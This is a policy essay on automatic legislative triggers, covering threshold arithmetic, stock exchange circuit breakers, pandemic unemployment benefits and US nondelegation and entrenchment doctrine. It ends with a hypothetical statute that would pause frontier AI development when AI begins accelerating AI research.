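| Measure | Cost if the trigger is false | Harm it would prevent | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety tests | $0.1 billion | $9.9 billion | 1% |
| Two-week pause | $2 billion | $18 billion | 10% |
| Year-long ban | $52 billion | $98 billion | 35% |

The tests should have a low threshold because they cost little, even though they would prevent much less harm than the ban. A measure that can be reversed quickly can also have a lower threshold, because a false trigger costs less. If officials could not lift the pause for ten weeks, a false trigger would cost $10 billion, and the required probability would rise from 10 to 36 percent.

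If one official puts the probability of a serious problem at 8 percent and another puts it at 20 percent, the formula implies that both should support the tests and oppose the ban. They need to settle their disagreement only to decide on the two-week pause.

The harm from a missed trigger is the hardest number to estimate. If the ban would prevent $10 trillion of harm, the formula justifies it at a probability of about 0.5 percent. Sarma and colleagues object that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution. The costs of regulation are also easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the inventions researchers never pursued. Even a cheap measure can become expensive if an unreliable indicator triggers it every few months.

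IFP tries to limit the harm a false trigger would do. It suggests early measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless, such as improving the government's expertise in testing AI. If research later crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research or useful applications. This would be less wasteful than a complete halt, because the staff and computers would still be doing valuable work.

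### Stock exchange circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have some of the fastest triggers in regular use. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below its previous close. A 13 percent fall from the same close stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall stops it for the rest of the day. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day.

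Almost every step in triggering a trading halt takes close to no time. The price reflects new trades immediately, computers publish it continuously, and nobody waits for an average or a panel of experts. The exchanges also run the systems on which people trade, so they can halt trading themselves.

Trading halted at the 7 percent line on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the pandemic spread. On the first three days the index closed below that level, including a fall of 12 percent on March 16. The halts gave investors time to read the news, check their orders and find cash. They were not meant to stop prices from falling. The index never reached the 13 percent line, but nobody can tell how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

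China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 4, 2016, a fall of 5 percent in a major index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on January 7, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the system that evening. The circuit breaker probably worsened the panic it was supposed to calm, because the thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart and investors had a reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the second one closed the market.

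Similarly, if a law paused AI development at a certain test score, a company close to that score might rush to finish its next model before the pause took effect. Applying the pause to training already under way would reduce this incentive.

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade services with one another. The breakers might first slow particular agents after a sudden rise in transactions, and would pause all nonessential activity after a more serious anomaly. The market would fully reopen only once analysts had identified the problem, whereas a stock exchange's first two halts end on schedule.

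A pause helps deliberation because the situation stops changing while people think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times its real speed, compressed into 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as today, it would advance by ten months' worth of current progress during a month of deliberation. The one-month pause that MacAskill proposes would give governments that month without the further progress.

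A pause works only if it covers every leading developer. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but no single organization controls all AI research. Data centers may be the nearest equivalent to an exchange. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data center operators and AI companies prepare ways to pause particular research workloads. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except one it favors.

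### Delivery in the spring of 2020

A trigger does not speed up delivery. Americans were filing about 280,000 new unemployment claims a week in mid-March 2020, and more than 6 million a week by the end of the month.

An office can take months to recover from a surge like this. Suppose it normally receives and can process 5,000 claims a week, and the surge leaves a backlog of 100,000. At that capacity, the backlog never shrinks. If the office doubles its capacity to 10,000 a week, new claims still take up half of it, so clearing the backlog takes 20 weeks.

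Congress passed its main relief law on March 27. The law created a new benefit for self-employed people and others without regular coverage, which states took more than five weeks on average to start paying. They had to write new application forms and find ways to check the earnings of people who had never been in their records. A trigger with the same rules would have saved the time Congress took to act, but states would still have had to do this work unless they had prepared beforehand.

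Old computer systems also limited what Congress could offer. Lawmakers had considered replacing each worker's lost wages in full, but many states could not program the calculation quickly. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week, roughly the gap between the average wage and the average benefit. Someone who had earned $500 a week and qualified for $250 in regular benefits received $850, while many higher earners still lost income.

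The tax authorities were faster because they already had bank details for many households. They sent more than 80 million relief payments within three weeks of the law's passage. The unemployment programs rushed out payments with weak checks, which let criminals claim benefits in other people's names. GAO later estimated that fraud cost the programs between $100 billion and $135 billion during the pandemic.

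Governments could use a capability trigger to prepare for an economic one. For example, when AI first completed month-long office projects, a law could release money for states to hire staff, update their software and test it with a simulated surge. Benefits would start only if unemployment rose. The threshold for releasing the money could be low, because even a false trigger would leave states with better unemployment offices. If these preparations cut the time to deliver benefits from five weeks to one, the total delay in the unemployment example would still be 67 weeks, but people who lost their jobs would get their money four weeks sooner.

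## Should a legislature fix its response before the emergency arrives?

A legislature that writes a trigger settles its response before anyone knows whom it will help or hurt. Suppose senators are deciding how to divide emergency job funds among the states. Before a slump, a senator can't tell whether her state will have 10 percent unemployment, so she has a reason to support a formula that is fair to every state. Once the slump begins, senators from the worst-hit states want more money to go to states with higher unemployment, and the others want equal shares. Similarly, a company has more reason to fight a limit on automated AI research when it is a month from reaching it.

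Bargaining during an emergency also favors the party that is hurt less by delay. If benefits have lapsed, that party can demand an unrelated concession for restoring them. With a trigger, the help continues while the parties argue. *Legislating crisis* (Kamin 2017) does offer a modest defense of the deadlines that Congress creates for itself, because they help it coordinate negotiations and enforce its deals. But that defense covers crises that Congress schedules, so it doesn't extend to a recession or a breakthrough in AI.

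People can also plan for a response if the law states it in advance. In April 2025 President Trump raised a tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent and, the next day, to 125 percent, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lists no tariff rates, so importers could not have looked up the increases beforehand. Swiss households, by contrast, could look up years ahead how much the carbon levy would rise if emissions missed their target.

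But legislators who act early know less. Ten states, counting the District of Columbia, have passed income tax cuts that take effect once state revenue reaches a set level or growth rate, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Revenue “Triggers” for State Tax Cuts Provide Illusion of Fiscal Responsibility*. The Center objects that lawmakers typically have no idea whether such cuts will be affordable or desirable by then. Suppose revenue reaches a $10 billion trigger because of a one-year stock market boom, and a tax cut worth $500 million a year takes effect. If revenue would have fallen to $9.6 billion the next year anyway, the state now has $9.1 billion. The problem is partly that the cut is permanent, and a law that also reversed the cut when revenue fell would have restored the tax.

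An AI emergency may be harder to foresee than a fall in revenue. A law written for mass layoffs would do nothing about a model that breaks into power companies' computers. Legislators can partly address this by automating measures that would help in most emergencies, such as hiring testers and updating payment systems, and deciding the rest later. Waiting has sometimes worked well. Congress's improvised benefit extensions reached weak labor markets at least as reliably as comparable automatic rules would have.

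Early decisions also bind later voters. A majority elected in 2026 could write a tax that first takes effect in 2036, even if most voters then oppose it and none of their representatives voted for it. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, describes a basic tension in making laws hard to change, which lets people rely on them but frustrates democratic majorities. But laws that a legislature passes in a panic also bind later voters, possibly for just as long.

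The last worry is that legislators will stop paying attention once a trigger is in place. Swiss legislators let the carbon levy reach its last step without adding another. But discretion can lead to neglect too. Dozens of emergencies that presidents have declared under IEEPA are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

### What US law allows

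The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing it to anyone else. Since 1813, the Supreme Court has held that a trigger does not break this rule merely because an official's finding changes what the law requires. That year, it upheld restrictions on British trade that had revived when President Madison proclaimed that France had stopped violating American neutral commerce, according to the annotated Constitution published by the Government Publishing Office (2017).

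The leading case is *Field v. Clark* (1892). An 1890 tariff law let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides into the country free of duty. If a country that exported them charged duties on American goods that the president found "unequal and unreasonable," he had to suspend the exemption for that country and apply the duties listed in the law. Importers argued that this made the president a legislator. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress had already decided what would happen and the president only had to determine whether the condition held. A valid trigger can therefore depend on an official's judgment rather than a number.

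In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld tariffs that changed with production costs. If an article cost $10 to make in the United States and $7 abroad, the duty would be $3, and it would rise to $4 if the foreign cost fell to $6. The Court said that Congress may delegate a task if it gives officials an "intelligible principle" to follow.

The Supreme Court's *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) shows where this permission ends. Congress had let the president cancel individual spending items within days of signing them into law. The Court struck this power down and named three differences from *Field*:

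- The trigger in the 1890 tariff law depended on something that had not yet happened when Congress passed it, while the later president canceled spending under the same conditions that Congress had just considered.
- The earlier president had a duty to act once he found the condition met, while the later one could choose.
- The earlier president carried out Congress's policy, while the later one replaced it with his own.

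An AI law that required a pause at a stated benchmark score would pass all three tests, but one that let the president cancel any AI rule he disliked would probably fail them.

### The 2025 ruling on delegation

The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a charge that adjusts itself every quarter. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their rate by a formula:

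Contribution rate = fund's projected expenses ÷ companies' projected revenue

For the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2 percent, so a company that expected $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. The statute sets no maximum rate. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress could not let an agency raise what amounted to a tax without a numerical limit.

The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. The statute requires the FCC to collect what is "sufficient" for the subsidies, which prevents it from collecting more, and specifies who may receive them and for which services. The majority added that a numerical limit might not restrain the agency, since a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would leave it free to charge almost anything.

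Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, wanted Congress to set the tax rate itself. He pointed out that the rate had grown from less than 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent without any change in the statute. A tax on AI companies that rises with unemployment could satisfy both sides if the law sets the rate for each level of unemployment.

The nondelegation doctrine is lenient. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935. One of them let the president ban shipments of certain oil without saying when he should do so. But the majority and the dissent in the 2025 case both accepted that Congress must give more guidance when more is at stake. Congress can let an agency define a grain elevator, but a pause in AI development could affect the whole economy, so a law providing for one should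 state its purpose, the condition that triggers it and its limits.

Under the ruling, Congress could probably also let a private group such as METR or Epoch AI calculate an indicator, provided that a federal agency kept the final say. A private company prepares the projections behind the FCC's rate, but the FCC reviews and can revise them before publishing the result. The FCC then has 14 days to make further changes before the rate becomes final.

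Drafters also need to name the measure they want. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA, which lets presidents "regulate" imports in an emergency, does not authorize tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority added that courts should demand clear authorization for such far-reaching powers even in emergencies. A president who tried to halt AI training under a vaguely worded emergency law would face the same objection, while a statute that expressly ordered the halt would avoid it.

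### Can Congress stop a later Congress from repealing a trigger?

Suppose Congress passes an AI law that forbids its own repeal for ten years. Under the traditional rule, one legislature cannot bind its successors, so the next Congress could repeal the whole law, including that ban.

Posner and Vermeule (2002) challenged this rule in *Legislative Entrenchment*, arguing that legislatures should be able to bind their successors unless a law violates some other part of the Constitution. Congress already limits its successors in practice when it borrows money or signs long contracts. An entrenched trigger would address the problem Kydland and Prescott identified, since a legislature could not abandon its plan as soon as the plan became painful.

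The main reply to Posner and Vermeule predates their article and comes from the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport. They argued in 1995 that if the Senate could prohibit all future tax increases, the prohibition would work exactly like a constitutional amendment, but the Constitution's amendment procedure requires much broader agreement than an ordinary law. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, quotes their argument. Roberts and Chemerinsky's *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003), a direct reply to Posner and Vermeule, also defends the traditional rule. Without it, a party that had just lost an election could lock in its policies for a decade before leaving office.

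The line between binding a future legislature and only obstructing it is unclear. For example, Congress could require special hearings or a larger majority before it considered a certain kind of bill. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) observes that some opponents of entrenchment would object to some of these hurdles, but nobody would object to all. Levinson and Sachs (2015) question whether it makes sense to forbid formal entrenchment while allowing politicians to entrench themselves by other means, such as drawing favorable districts or restricting who can vote.

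For most triggers, the traditional rule is probably better. A mistaken threshold for AI could do more harm every month, and nobody could correct it if the law could not be amended. Even without special protection, triggers are hard to remove. If the president vetoes a repeal, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The president and 34 senators can therefore keep a trigger in force even if everyone else in Congress wants to repeal it.

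### Designs that leave room for judgment

Legislators can combine an automatic start with a later decision in several ways.

| Design | What happens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Default with an override | The measure continues unless legislators vote it down | Majority consent, since a minority can keep it in force |
| Expedited vote | The trigger forces a quick vote | Certainty about the result, and time for amendments |
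| Official certification | Someone confirms the condition before the measure starts | Speed, and protection from political pressure |
| Short first step that expires | The measure ends on a set date unless legislators extend it | Protection if they cannot agree |
| Tiers | Stronger measures start at higher thresholds | Simplicity, and a full response to a sudden jump |
| Off-switch | The measure ends when the indicator recovers | Help for people who recover later than the average |
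| Scheduled review | Legislators must reconsider the rule regularly | Predictability |

Whether a measure continues by default or expires determines who benefits from a deadlock. Supporters of a continuing measure already in force need only block its repeal, but when a measure expires, its supporters have to pass a new law, which 41 senators can usually stop. A continuing default therefore suits measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as reporting, while an expiry date suits a costly ban. One trade statute, for example, limits a temporary import surcharge to 15 percent and 150 days, according to the Supreme Court.

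Expedited votes can reduce a minority's power to block legislation. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) describes procedures that lawmakers have developed to get around gridlock. Some remove the threat of a filibuster, the Senate tactic of blocking a bill that lacks 60 votes. But lawmakers can still reject a measure in an expedited vote. Alarms have the same weakness, though a Brookings (2016) summary of Kamin's work notes that they are easier to enact than automatic adjustments.

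Certification has become harder to protect from politics. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not order budget cuts. On June 29, 2026, it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. He can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors the same day.

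Congress can still require a commission to have a minimum number of members present or to act by a large majority. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. If the commission had to vote to start the measure, a president could therefore block it by dismissing two or three members. Dismissals would leave the measure in force if it started automatically and the commission had to vote to stop it. The president could still try to end it by appointing allies, but the Senate would normally have to confirm them.

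### An illustrative AI trigger

The hypothetical law below combines these designs. It is meant to give Congress a month to decide what to do if AI begins to speed up its own development.

| Clause | Choice made | Objection it meets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. This law gives Congress time to respond if AI starts to accelerate AI research. It does not limit any other power to respond to AI. | A narrow purpose that leaves other powers alone | The emergency may be of an unforeseen kind |
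| 2. It covers every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including models for internal use. | Compute decides only who must take part | Small companies would bear needless costs |
| 3. Condition A: AI does at least half of a company's AI research with only high-level human supervision. Condition B: the company's best model succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people 160 hours, or at the longest tasks in the test. | Two indicators of different kinds | A single measure is easy to game |
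| 4. A federal office assesses both conditions within 30 days of a model's first internal use and publishes the results within 7 more days. Outside evaluators may help, but the office approves the figures. | Private expertise with a federal decision | Private groups should not decide when a law applies |
| 5. If the office misses the deadline, step one begins. | Silence starts the lighter measure | Officials could block the law by doing nothing |
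| 6. Step one: a company that meets either condition gives federal testers full access and reports to them weekly for two years. | A low threshold for a cheap measure | Waiting for certainty takes too long |
| 7. Step two: if a company meets both conditions, all covered companies stop developing more capable models for 30 days, including work under way. Safety tests and security repairs continue. | A high threshold for a short pause that expires | A false trigger would do lasting harm |
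| 8. A five-member board may cancel the pause within 14 days, by four votes, if it finds an error in the results. | Officials can stop the pause but need not start it | No formula anticipates every case |
| 9. Each chamber votes within 20 days on whether to end or extend the pause. An ordinary law can do either. | A fast vote with no special majority | Later voters would be bound |
| 10. The office rehearses the response in public every six months. The law lapses after three years unless Congress renews it. | Regular practice and a forced review | Legislators would stop paying attention |

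Suppose a company starts using a new model internally on March 1, and the model meets both conditions. The office finishes its assessment by March 31 and publishes the results by April 7, when the pause begins. The board has until April 21 to cancel the pause. Both chambers must vote by April 27, and the pause ends on May 7 unless Congress extends it.

The delay before the pause is 37 days. If AI were progressing ten times as fast as today, it would advance about as much in that time as it now does in a year. The drafters could shorten the delay by requiring an assessment before a company uses a model at all, but then every company would have to wait for the office, even if its model turned out to be ordinary.

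Some choices in this draft are hard to defend in every case. A model that completes the longest tasks in the test meets Condition B, because otherwise the trigger could not fire once AI could handle tasks longer than any in the test. But if the office fell behind in writing longer tasks, an ordinary model could meet the condition. Condition A guards against a needless pause in that case, although it depends on records that companies keep themselves.

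Step one ends on a set date because AI capabilities, unlike unemployment, seldom fall. If the duties ended only when the indicators fell, they might never end, even if better safeguards had made them unnecessary. The disadvantage of a set date is that the reports could stop after two years, when AI is more capable than ever, unless Congress renews the duty.

Clause 9 cannot legally guarantee a vote, because a later House or Senate could waive it, as the House did with the procedures for the Medicare board. The president could also veto a bill to end or extend the pause. These are further reasons to limit the pause to 30 days, so that it ends on time even if Congress and the president agree on nothing.

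The draft does not solve the problem of foreign competitors. A US statute cannot halt training in China, so companies would argue that the pause gave their rivals a month's advantage. Congress could make the pause conditional on similar action abroad, much as the 1890 tariff trigger depended on other countries' duties. But then the pause could not begin until foreign governments acted, and a single refusal could prevent it.
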